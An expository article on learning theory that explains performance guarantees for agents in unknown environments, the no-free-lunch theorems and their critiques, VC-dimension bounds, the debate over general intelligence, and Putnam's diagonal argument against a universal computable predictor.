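# Guaranteed success in unknown or adversarial environments: no-free-lunch theorems and the limits of universal induction

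## What it means to guarantee success in an unknown environment

In the theory of learning and decision-making, a performance guarantee is a proof that a given way of behaving succeeds in every environment of a stated class. The guarantee applies as long as the real environment belongs to that class, even if no one knows which member it is. Proofs of this kind come from several fields. Statistical learning theorists study how many examples a program needs before it classifies new ones correctly. Reinforcement learning researchers study agents that learn to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Algorithmic information theorists treat prediction as weighing the computer programs that could have produced the data. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether past observations support any prediction at all.

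### Agents, environments and tasks

An agent acts, an environment returns an input, and the exchange repeats. The history is the record of actions and inputs up to a given moment. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. The environment is a rule that gives the next input for every history and action.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define both rules as plain functions, so a policy and an environment together generate exactly one infinite sequence of actions and inputs. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lets chance into both. The policy π then gives a probability for each action and the environment μ a probability for each input, and the probability of a whole history is the product, over its steps, of

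π(action | history so far) × μ(input | history so far, action).

Leike uses a robot as an example. Its actions are motor movements and data sent over a network, its inputs are camera and sensor readings, and its history is all its past actions and inputs. Leike concedes that the strict separation between agent and environment suits a chess program better than a robot, because a robot's computer is part of the environment it acts on.

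A task adds a standard of success, which may be a condition on the history ("the light comes on within ten steps") or a number computed from the history. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) pairs an environment with a function that scores complete histories, and counts an agent as successful when its expected score reaches a stated threshold. In reinforcement learning, the score is usually a sum of rewards that the agent reads from its inputs, with later rewards counting for less. A condition on the history fits the same scheme if histories that meet it score 1 and all others score 0.

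Prediction is the special case in which actions have no effect on inputs. A weather forecaster acts by announcing a probability of rain, which doesn't change whether it rains. The forum essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls such environments "oblivious". Learning is much easier in them because a bad guess cannot affect what happens later, and the forecaster can see afterwards how every other guess would have done.

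### Two buttons and a light

An agent has a box with two buttons and a light, and its task is to turn the light on. Only one button works, and once pressed, the light stays on. The environment is either L, where the left button works, or R, where the right one does. At first, the agent gets a single press.

In L, pressing left wins. In R, pressing right wins. So for every environment there is a policy that wins in it. Yet no policy is sure to win in both, since left fails in R and right fails in L. The two statements differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

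- For every environment there is a policy that wins. (True.)
- There is a policy that wins in every environment. (False.)

Guaranteed success requires a single policy, fixed before the environment is known, that succeeds in every environment under consideration. If each environment merely has some policy that succeeds in it, this means only that someone who already knew how the environment worked could succeed. The two claims are easy to confuse in ordinary language, where "each of these problems has a solution" sounds close to "something solves all of these problems".

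If the agent can press twice, it can guarantee success by pressing left and then right. This policy wins in both environments without using the light. Researchers in automated planning call such a policy a conformant plan, which *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines as one that reaches the goal from all possible initial states and under all uncertain effects of the actions. Their standard puzzle is the "bomb in the toilet", which *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* traces to McDermott in 1987. One of several packages holds a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet disarms it. Dunking every package works wherever the bomb is. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* includes a variant in which each dunk clogs the toilet and blocks the next one. With two packages and no way to flush,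 this variant is equivalent to the single-press game, because the agent can dunk only one package.

Often the agent has to observe the results of its actions. Suppose the dead button also switches the light off, and the light must be on at the end. "Left, then right" now fails in L. The policy that works is to press left, then press left again if the light is on and right if it is off. *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* (2011) makes the same distinction for the bomb puzzle, between plans without branches and conditional plans that can use a metal detector. A policy therefore has to be a rule over histories, because a fixed list of actions can't respond to what the agent observes.

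A guarantee of success by a deadline can let the deadline vary with the environment or require the same one for all environments. If one button in a row of n is live, pressing each in order wins within n presses, and no policy can guarantee a win in fewer. If the row is infinite, the same policy still eventually wins in every environment, but it misses a deadline of 1,000 presses if the live button is number 1,001. No policy can guarantee a win by a single deadline in every environment, because any fixed number of presses leaves some buttons untried.

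The same gap runs through statistical learning. A learner sees n labelled examples from an unknown source and must classify new ones; its error is the probability that it gets a new one wrong. The classical theory bounds the error after n examples over all sources at once, which lets the worst source change as n grows. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, instead hold the source still and ask how fast one learner's error falls on it, with constants that may differ from source to source. Assuming that the allowed rules include some with error as close to zero as one likes, and setting aside trivial cases, they proved that only three answers are possible: the error can fall exponentially, or in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. (*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and finds four.)

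A learner can be guaranteed to succeed and still learn arbitrarily slowly. Even if any rule might link examples to labels, under mild conditions there is a single learner whose expected error goes to zero for every source of data. But for any error bound that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some source keeps that learner's expected error at or above the bound at infinitely many sample sizes. Nobody can therefore say in advance how much data will be enough.

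### Looser standards of success

For most interesting classes of environments, no policy can guarantee success by a deadline, so researchers use several weaker standards.

| Criterion | What the proof must show for one policy |
|---|---|
| Certain success | In every environment of the class, the history meets the condition by step T. |
| Success with high probability | In every environment, the history meets the condition by step T with probability at least 1 − δ. |
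| Average success under a prior | The probability of success (or the expected score), averaged over the class with stated weights, reaches a stated level. |
| Success in the limit | In every environment, the agent eventually succeeds for good, or its score approaches the best possible. The time this takes may depend on the environment. |
| Low regret | In every environment, the agent's total reward falls short of the best of some stated alternatives by no more than a stated amount. |

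An agent can act at random. With a single press, an agent that tosses a fair coin wins with probability ½ in L and ½ in R. No policy does better in both, because one that presses left with probability p wins with probability p in L and 1 − p in R, and one of those numbers is at most ½. The environment can also be random. If the live button works only half the time, an agent that alternates for twenty presses tries each button ten times and fails with probability 1/1,024. More presses reduce that probability, but never to zero. For tasks with rewards, Leike gives the corresponding criterion, "probably approximately correct", which requires that after some step that depends only on ε and δ, the agent's expected future reward stays within ε of the best achievable, with probability above 1 − δ. Leike thinks concrete results of this kind are probably out of reach for very large classes of environments.

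A high average success rate can hide complete failure in one environment. Someone who gives L a weight of 0.9 can press left and report a success rate of 90%, even though this policy always fails in R. Averages are still useful to someone who wants success everywhere. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that if the class is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list, and every member has positive weight, then average regret goes to zero as the agent's horizon lengthens exactly when regret goes to zero in each environment separately. However, regret can take much longer to become small in environments with little weight, because in an environment with a weight of one in a million, it can be a million times the average.

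The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates success in the limit with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and must say whether all of them are black. A bold method answers yes from the first black raven and changes its answer if a raven of another colour turns up. This method eventually settles on the right answer, whatever the ornithologist observes. If every raven is black, a sceptical method that asserts only what the evidence entails never answers. The bold method answers correctly in that case, but the ornithologist never learns that the answer is final. Success with certainty would require the evidence to settle the question at some point, which a run of black ravens never does.

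Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two limit criteria for rewards. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible to vanish. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap, averaged over time, vanish, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, under the usual geometric discounting of later rewards, no policy meets the strong criterion, but there is a policy that meets the weak one, although no program can carry it out. As Leike remarks, any finite number of steps is irrelevant to either criterion, so an agent could waste its first billion steps without failing.

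Regret compares the agent's reward with what alternative policies would earn in the same environment. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the light is on, over T steps. "Left, then right" earns T in L and T − 1 in R, while the best policy earns T in each. Its regret is at most 1, so regret per step goes to zero as T grows. This depends on the second press repairing the first. If a wrong press broke the light for good, which would make it a trap, regret would grow with every step. In a third environment, where neither button works, no policy can turn on the light. Adding it rules out guaranteeing success across all three environments, either with certainty or with high probability, but every policy has zero regret there. Regret can therefore be bounded even where success is impossible, and useful bounds exist even against an opponent who picks every outcome, but a low regret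 bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn any reward.

A criterion for success can be so weak that every policy meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the single-press game, pressing left is Pareto optimal, and so is pressing right or choosing between them with any weighted coin. Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class containing all computable environments.

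### Unknown and adversarial environments

An unknown environment need not be adversarial, but a guarantee that holds for every environment in a class also covers a rival who must choose one of them in advance. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and a rival who knows its policy decides before play begins which one wins, trying to make the agent lose. With one press, an agent that always presses the same button loses, and one that tosses a fair coin wins with probability ½. With two presses, an agent can press left and then right, and win whichever button the rival chose.

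A rival who can react has more power. If the rival sees each press before connecting the wires, the light never comes on, and flipping coins no longer helps. No policy wins against such a box, so even the weak statement that each environment has some winning policy is false here.

In a proof, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment that falls between these cases. Given a deterministic policy π, the environment returns reward 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one π would take, and 0 otherwise. This rule is fixed, like the wiring of L, and nobody changes it in response to the agent. An agent that always acted differently from π would collect the full reward at every step, but π itself gets nothing. An environment that is merely unknown can therefore be as bad for a particular policy as any adversary, provided the class of environments contains it. If π is computable, this environment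 is too.

### Programs, priors and Hume's problem

An object is computable if some program produces it, with no limit on time or memory. For an environment, the program must take the history and the latest action and return the next input, or its probability to any desired accuracy. The Church–Turing thesis, a hypothesis rather than a theorem, holds that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything people intuitively regard as computable. Lattimore and Hutter extend this to physics, allowing for random noise, and conclude that the computable environments are the largest class of interest. Leike adds that current physical theories are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy holds finite information. The class is enormous, but it omits most of what mathematics allows, because all programs can be put in a numbered list and there are too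 many infinite sequences of inputs to list that way. Limiting environments to computable ones also does not make every task feasible. Majumdar points out that an unrestricted class of tasks can encode problems no program solves, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts. If the class is narrowed until success is possible, the content of the guarantee lies entirely in how the class was narrowed.

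A universal computer is a single machine that can run every program. Given a description of any other machine and that machine's data, it produces the same output. An ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory had no limit. Universality makes it easier to study all computable environments together, because one machine's programs cover the whole class and their lengths give a first measure of how complicated each environment is. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. This length depends on which universal computer is used, but for any two of them the difference never exceeds a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. For short programs, that constant may be most of the total length.

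A prior is the set of weights that a learner gives its hypotheses before it has any data. The weights add up to one. L and R can have equal weights, but the hypotheses in an infinite list cannot, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Some must therefore start with more weight than others. After each input, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the input, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the learner starts with 0.9 on L and 0.1 on R, presses left, and sees no light. If the live button always works, the weight on L drops to zero. If it works half the time, L keeps 0.45 against 0.1 for R, which rescales to about 0.82. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, so many guarantees assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. A universal prior gives positive weight to everything a program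 can express, usually with more weight on shorter programs.

None of this explains why the past should be a guide to the future. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that pure reasoning cannot rule out a change in the course of nature, because such a change implies no contradiction. He also argued that an appeal to experience would be circular, because all arguments from experience already suppose that the future will conform to the past. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls this supposition the Uniformity Principle.

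A performance guarantee makes the supposition in Hume's argument explicit, as a choice of environment class, but does not refute the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which emeralds are examined one at a time and are either all green or green up to some unknown moment and blue ever after. The rule "conjecture that all are green until a blue one appears, then conjecture the switch" settles on the truth in every such world. A rule that always expects the switch to come next fails if all emeralds are green. The guarantee for the first rule depends on the assumption that the colour changes at most once, and it no longer holds if the colours can follow any sequence.

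## No-free-lunch theorems for a target drawn at random from all possibilities

If emeralds can change colour any number of times, the next one could be any colour, whatever the colours of those already examined. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. When every possible rule linking inputs to outputs counts equally, no learning method does better on average than guessing on inputs it has not seen, and a learner that does better than guessing on some problems does worse on others. David Wolpert, who published the best-known versions in the 1990s, credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler.

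In most of these theorems the environment is a fixed function, the target, which gives every input a label. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to predict the rest.

### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version whose proof needs only counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, with m smaller than n. Then:

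- exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with everything the learner has seen;
- for any unseen input and any label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that input that label.

A function that agrees with the data must match the m seen labels but can take any of k labels on each of the other n−m inputs, so there are k^(n−m) such functions. If we also fix the label of one unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of them remain. This number is the same whichever label we fix, so the data make no label for that input more likely than another.

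Any prediction for an unseen input is therefore right for 1/k of the functions that fit the data. The proof uses no property of the learner, so it applies equally to a neural network, a coin toss and a method that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

Learners share the same distribution of errors, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning, from the record of earlier mornings, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 2^7 = 128 deterministic rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. This is because, given a rule and a list of its right and wrong guesses, one can work out the history day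 by day, so each of the 8 possible lists matches exactly one history for that rule.

### Three points and two curves

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). By the counting result, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) still fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion).

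Most people would guess the identity function, f₁(x) = x, and answer 0. But consider the cubic

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19),

where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the data as well as f₁ does. Its answer is f₂(0) = 9.

f₁ and f₂ each belong to a family of 361 polynomials: the straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A fit to three points is stronger evidence when the function comes from one of these families than when it comes from all 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, which are more than enough to fit any three points. But someone who began with the family of cubics would have the same statistical grounds for trusting f₂ as someone who began with the lines has for trusting f₁. The lines predict well and these cubics badly if the target is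 f₁, and the reverse holds if it is f₂.

The second family seems contrived, because its leading terms come from a function built to fit these three points. Requiring the learner to choose its family before seeing the data would prevent this, but it would not determine which family to choose. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe general rule either. The step function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is just as easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

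### What a uniform prior does after updating

Suppose the learner gives all 19^19 functions the same weight and updates on each observation. Each observation removes the functions that disagree with it and leaves the others with equal weights. After the three observations, the probability that f(0) = 0 is 19^15/19^16 = 1/19, the same as at the start. If the learner then sees fifteen more points and finds f(x) = x at every one, its probability for any given label at the last point is still 1/19. The learner has updated correctly, but its observations give it no information about the inputs it hasn't seen.

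Replacing the prior with trial and error doesn't help. A statistician could draw a random function that fits the training data, test it on held-out points, and repeat until one passes. The function that passes is right on the training and held-out points, but its values on all other points are as random as before.

### Averages over all targets

The theorem that Wolpert published in 1996 allows the labels themselves to be random. Each input x has a probability p(x) that its label is 1 rather than 0, and the theorem averages over all such assignments, with each p(x) drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The learner receives a sample of labelled examples and produces a classifier. Its off-training-set error is the probability that the classifier gets a new input wrong, given that the input was not in the sample. In the restatement by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, for every learner,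 every distribution of inputs and every sample size that leaves some inputs unseen,

average off-training-set error = 1/2,

where the average runs over the assignments p and over the samples they produce. The sample contains no information about p(x) at an unseen x, and p(x) averages ½, so either prediction is wrong half the time. The restriction to unseen inputs is essential. On an input it has met before, a learner can beat chance by repeating the label it saw. The theorem also counts every mistake equally, and it can fail under other ways of scoring errors.

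Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. A search algorithm looks for a good value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. It never repeats a point, and it chooses each one based on the values found so far. The score can be anything computed from the list of values found. Averaged over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, every algorithm has the same score after the same number of evaluations. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of a search for low values, where an algorithm that moves downhill loses to one that moves uphill on as many functions as it wins, if wins are weighted by size.

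The result also holds for an average over any set of functions that is closed under permutation, meaning that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function that assigns the same values to the points in a different arrangement. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, with equal weights, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The possible environments for a row of n buttons with one live button form such a set. Any order of pressing finds the live button first in one environment, second in another, and so on, for an average of (n + 1)/2 presses. The reason is the same as in the oatmeal example, since an algorithm and its list of results together determine the function's values at the points searched so far. If the agent knows that the live button is in the left half of the row, the set is no longer closed, and starting from the left beats starting from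 the right. The set of functions whose neighbouring points have similar values is not closed either, because most rearrangements destroy the similarity.

### A worst case for every learner

A textbook version of the theorem, for two labels, assumes no probability distribution over targets. If the sample size is less than half the number of inputs, then for every learner there is a target and a distribution of inputs for which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error after seeing the sample is at least 1/8. This error is measured over all inputs, including those in the sample. Another learner that always answers with that target would make no errors, so the failure is not due to noise or to an impossible task.

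1. Choose 2m inputs and let the examples come from them with equal probability. There are 2^(2m) ways to label these inputs.
2. A sample of m examples leaves at least m inputs unseen. Pair up the labellings that differ only at one unseen input. The learner sees the same data under both and makes the same prediction, so it is wrong under exactly one of them. Its error on unseen inputs therefore averages ½ over all labellings, and its error on all 2m inputs averages at least ¼.
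3. If the average over labellings is at least ¼, some single labelling gives an expected error of at least ¼.
4. Under that labelling, suppose the error had less than a 1/7 chance of reaching 1/8. Its expected value would then be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = ¼, which contradicts step 3.

Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, give a version for p labels, in which the expected error is at least (p − 1)/(2p). This bound is ¼ for two labels and approaches ½ as p grows. They also address the objection that the worst case spreads the inputs evenly, which real data seldom do. They measure the effective number of inputs by the exponential of the Rényi entropy, which equals the actual number if all inputs are equally likely and is smaller if a few dominate. Even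 if a learner knows that this effective number is at most 2n₀, there is a target and a distribution for which n₀ examples are too few. Uneven data can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but some minimum of this kind remains.

| Theorem | What it covers | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting version | Predictions at an unseen input | Average over all functions that fit the data |
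| Wolpert, 1996 | Error on unseen inputs | Average over all assignments of label probabilities, for any distribution of inputs |
| Wolpert and Macready, 1997 | Any score computed from the values a search finds | Average over all functions, or over a set closed under permutation |
| Textbook version | Error on all inputs | Worst case: for each learner, at least one bad target |

If a learner's error averages ½ over all targets, its error on some target must be at least ½, so an average-case result implies a worst-case one. The converse does not hold, because a learner could fail on the target built against it and still do well on nearly every target that anyone will meet. The worst-case theorem therefore cannot show that all learners are equally good, and the average-case results show it only if we accept how they weight the targets.

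### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to weights chosen from experience. Someone who has solved many prediction problems could choose weights this way, by favouring in the next problem the sort of functions that tended to occur in the earlier ones.

A learner faces N problems in turn, each of which ends by revealing a whole function from n inputs to k labels. After m problems, the rest can turn out in k^((N−m)n) ways, and each of the k^n possible functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. This follows from the first result if we number the k^n functions and treat each number as a label. The series of problems is then a single function from problem numbers to labels, with N in place of n and k^n in place of k. If all series have equal weight, a learner that has met a thousand identity functions has no more reason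 to expect another than to expect any other function.

Biological evolution might seem to be a case of learning from nothing. In a toy model by the same researchers, each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the 19 inputs, and every day it faces one input and survives only if its output equals that input. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 passes a test on a new input, because selection does the same arithmetic as updating a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a real population would not start out uniform, since simple molecular machinery computes some functions far more readily than others. Selection can then build on that bias, but it did not create it. (A later section takes up priors that favour short programs.)

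Despite this result, a learner that starts with some bias towards repeated patterns can use past experience to strengthen or refine that bias from one problem to the next. But experience alone cannot supply the first such bias.

### Are all learners equally unjustified?

Wolpert concluded in 1996 that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learning methods, holds back part of the data and picks the method that makes the fewest errors on that part, whereas anti-cross-validation picks the method that makes the most. Both are fixed rules that turn data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and neither does better than the other on unseen inputs when averaged over all targets.

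In the 2020 essay, Wolpert presents the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a belief about the world. For any distribution over targets, an algorithm's performance is the sum of its results on each target, weighted by that target's probability. An algorithm therefore does well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution. Pointing out that the real world isn't uniform doesn't justify choosing a particular algorithm, because the departure from uniformity might just as well favour a rival. Wolpert also proves that an algorithm that beats another over some set of distributions does correspondingly worse over all the others. Scientists who trust cross-validation must be relying on some assumption about which targets occur, and Wolpert notes that nobody has formalized it.

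Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption behind the theorems "misguided". If every raven so far has been black, they ask, is the next one really as likely to be white, or half black and half white? Equal weights amount to a strong opinion that there is no pattern to find, though they can look like an absence of opinion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that a uniform prior over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s gives probability 1 to the sequences that no program can produce, so someone who holds this prior is certain in advance that the world is not computable.

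This shows that the uniform prior needs a justification as much as any other, but not which prior is right. Rathmanner and Hutter's evidence that the world is structured is that assuming structure has generally worked in practice. Hume called this kind of argument circular, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that the same criticism applies to a similar assumption by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

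Wolpert had argued in 1996 that the uniform distribution is not an atypical case, because averaging over all distributions produces it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average also needs weights, and the choice of those weights needs justifying too. In their view, the burden of proof is on whoever asserts that algorithms are equivalent. Without the uniform weights, they conclude only that every rule that turns data alone into predictions performs badly in some situation where another rule performs well. This rules out a universal learner but does not make cross-validation and its opposite equivalent.

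### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods need two things from the user, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate classifiers. The best-known method of this kind, empirical risk minimization, picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Suppose the model F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one source. Then, whatever the source,

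expected error of the chosen candidate ≤ lowest error in F + √(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is below 0.02. A perverse method that picks the candidate with the most mistakes comes equally close to the highest error in F. Similar bounds separate cross-validation from anti-cross-validation, as long as the number of methods under comparison is not exponentially large in the sample size. Given a model, then, some methods are provably better than others.

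This seems to conflict with Wolpert's theorem that the sensible method and the perverse one both average an error of ½. Wolpert objects that such positive results usually count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. The results also hold the target fixed and average over samples, which he considers backwards, because in practice the sample is known and the target isn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting the seen inputs often makes a negligible difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, it changes the error by less than about one in a million on average. They reconcile the theorems by pointing out that if the target is random and the sample is large enough for the bound to be tight, every candidate in F has an error near ½. The sensible method still comes close to the best candidate, but that candidate predicts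 little better than chance.

The bound also shows that a model is useful for generalizing only if it leaves out most labellings. If F contains every possible labelling of N inputs, then ln|F| = N ln 2, and the last term falls to 0.1 only when the sample is about 35 times as large as N. But a model that leaves out most labellings may also leave out every good one.

For infinite models, ln|F| is no use, and learning theorists replace it with a quantity that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. A model shatters a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of that set. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Take the classifiers that give every number below some threshold the label 1 and all others the label 0. They shatter any single number, but no pair, because none of them labels the smaller number 0 and the larger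 one 1. So d = 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. If one threshold fits the source perfectly, 106 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with probability 99%. In general, a number of examples proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to come within ε of the best classifier in the model with probability 1 − δ, for every source of data. If d is infinite, no sample size is enough for every source. The model then shatters sets of every size, and the four-step proof above works on any shattered set of 2m inputs. A finite VC dimension is thus exactly what stops that proof from working at every sample size.

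All these guarantees leave the choice of model to the user. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that justifying this choice leads back to earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and eventually to Hume's problem. They also concede that the division between method and model is less clear for deep neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the set of networks alone rules out few functions, and much of the bias seems to lie in how training selects among the networks that fit the data.

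A learner can do without a model if it only needs to succeed in the limit. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2021), Steve Hanneke lets the target be essentially any function and drops the assumption that examples are independent. On some streams of inputs, no learner can succeed for every target. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each is new, and the earlier labels place no constraint on the next one. Hanneke constructed a single learner whose long-run average error goes to zero, for every target, on every stream where any learner could achieve this. It keeps adjusting to new inputs after its labelled examples end. In 2022, Moïse Blanchard found a learner with the same property for the case where the learner sees the correct label after each guess. Both learners work without being told what kind of stream they face, but they come with no bound on how long success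 will take.

### The argument against general intelligence

Some researchers have used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible or ill-defined. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that a system competent at everything computable is not feasible, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. They also argue that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so an agent that concentrates on a few will outperform it. They propose replacing the goal of generality with the goal of learning important new tasks quickly.

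Majumdar argues that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies how likely each task is, since all learners do equally well under a uniform average. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest expected score across all possible weightings of the tasks equals its score on its worst task.

That last result holds for any list of numbers, since the smallest entry is never above the average. It doesn't imply that the smallest entry is low. In the two-button game, an agent with one press can't guarantee a score above ½, but an agent with two presses can guarantee a score of 1. Whether one agent can do well on every task in a list depends on whether the tasks conflict. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that tasks conflict when the list contains all functions, or all rearrangements of the same values, but they don't prove this for the far smaller set of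 tasks that people want done.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the group's position confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the human brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

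The answer is correct about the space of all functions. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of 300 yes-or-no features takes 2^300 bits to write down, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this limit applies to every physical system, however specialized, and almost all the functions it excludes are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. The theorems also don't support specialization, because a specialist does no better than a generalist when performance is averaged uniformly over all functions. The case for specialization rests on the argument from energy, which is strong if the tasks have nothing in common and weaker if learning one task helps with another.

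Rathmanner and Hutter objected in 2011 that the theorems, taken at face value, would make general learning futile, which contradicts experience. Their counterexample is Solomonoff induction, which assumes that the data have some computable structure but does not specify what kind.

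## A sequence built to defeat its predictor

Solomonoff assumed that some program produces the data. In the simplest case, the data is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor guesses each bit before it appears. This assumption excludes almost all the sequences that a uniform average counts, so the no-free-lunch theorems for averages no longer apply. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no predictor that is itself a program succeeds on all the remaining sequences. His proof uses no average or prior. He showed how to build, bit by bit, a computable sequence on which any given predictor of this kind is always wrong.

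### Six bits against the majority rule

The construction works on any predictor that answers 0 or 1 for every finite history:

1. Run the predictor on the empty history and write the opposite of its answer.
2. Run the predictor on all the bits written so far and write the opposite of its answer as the next bit.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

Take the rule "predict the bit that has occurred more often so far, and predict 0 if there is a tie".

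| Bits so far | Prediction | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 101010…, and the majority rule gets every bit wrong. Another simple rule, which predicts 1 first and then the opposite of the previous bit, gets every bit right. But the same construction applied to this second rule produces 000000…, which the majority rule predicts perfectly.

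If the predictor is a program, another program can write the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each answer. Every computable predictor therefore has some computable sequence on which it never stops erring. As in the two-button game, no single predictor works for every sequence, even though each sequence has a predictor that works for it. For a computable sequence, that predictor runs the program that generates the sequence one step ahead and gets every bit right.

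The sequence is fixed in advance, like Lattimore and Hutter's environment, which rewards an agent only for departing from a given policy. The predictor is as wrong at the millionth bit as at the first, so more data does not help.

### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam's target was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam argued that no such definition could be adequate. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, restates the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a method of prediction:

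- It converges on every computable pattern. After enough bits that fit the pattern, its probability for the pattern's next bit rises above ½ and stays there.
- It is computable.

One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam argued that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he would only consider laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. They disagreed about the environment class, and only Carnap's class is small enough for a computable method to cover.

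Putnam also thought that scientists escape the conflict. They propose hypotheses over time and rely on the earliest one that still fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually adopt it and keep it. Sterkenburg objects that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, which no program could provide in full. Suppose a program could list every computable sequence, one per row. Another program could then flip the first bit of the first row, the second bit of the second row and so on, producing a computable sequence that differs from every row. Listing all programs is easy, but some of them write a few bits and then stall, and no program can remove exactly those. If scientists have a complete supply of hypotheses, a Bayesian predictor with the same supply would do as well.

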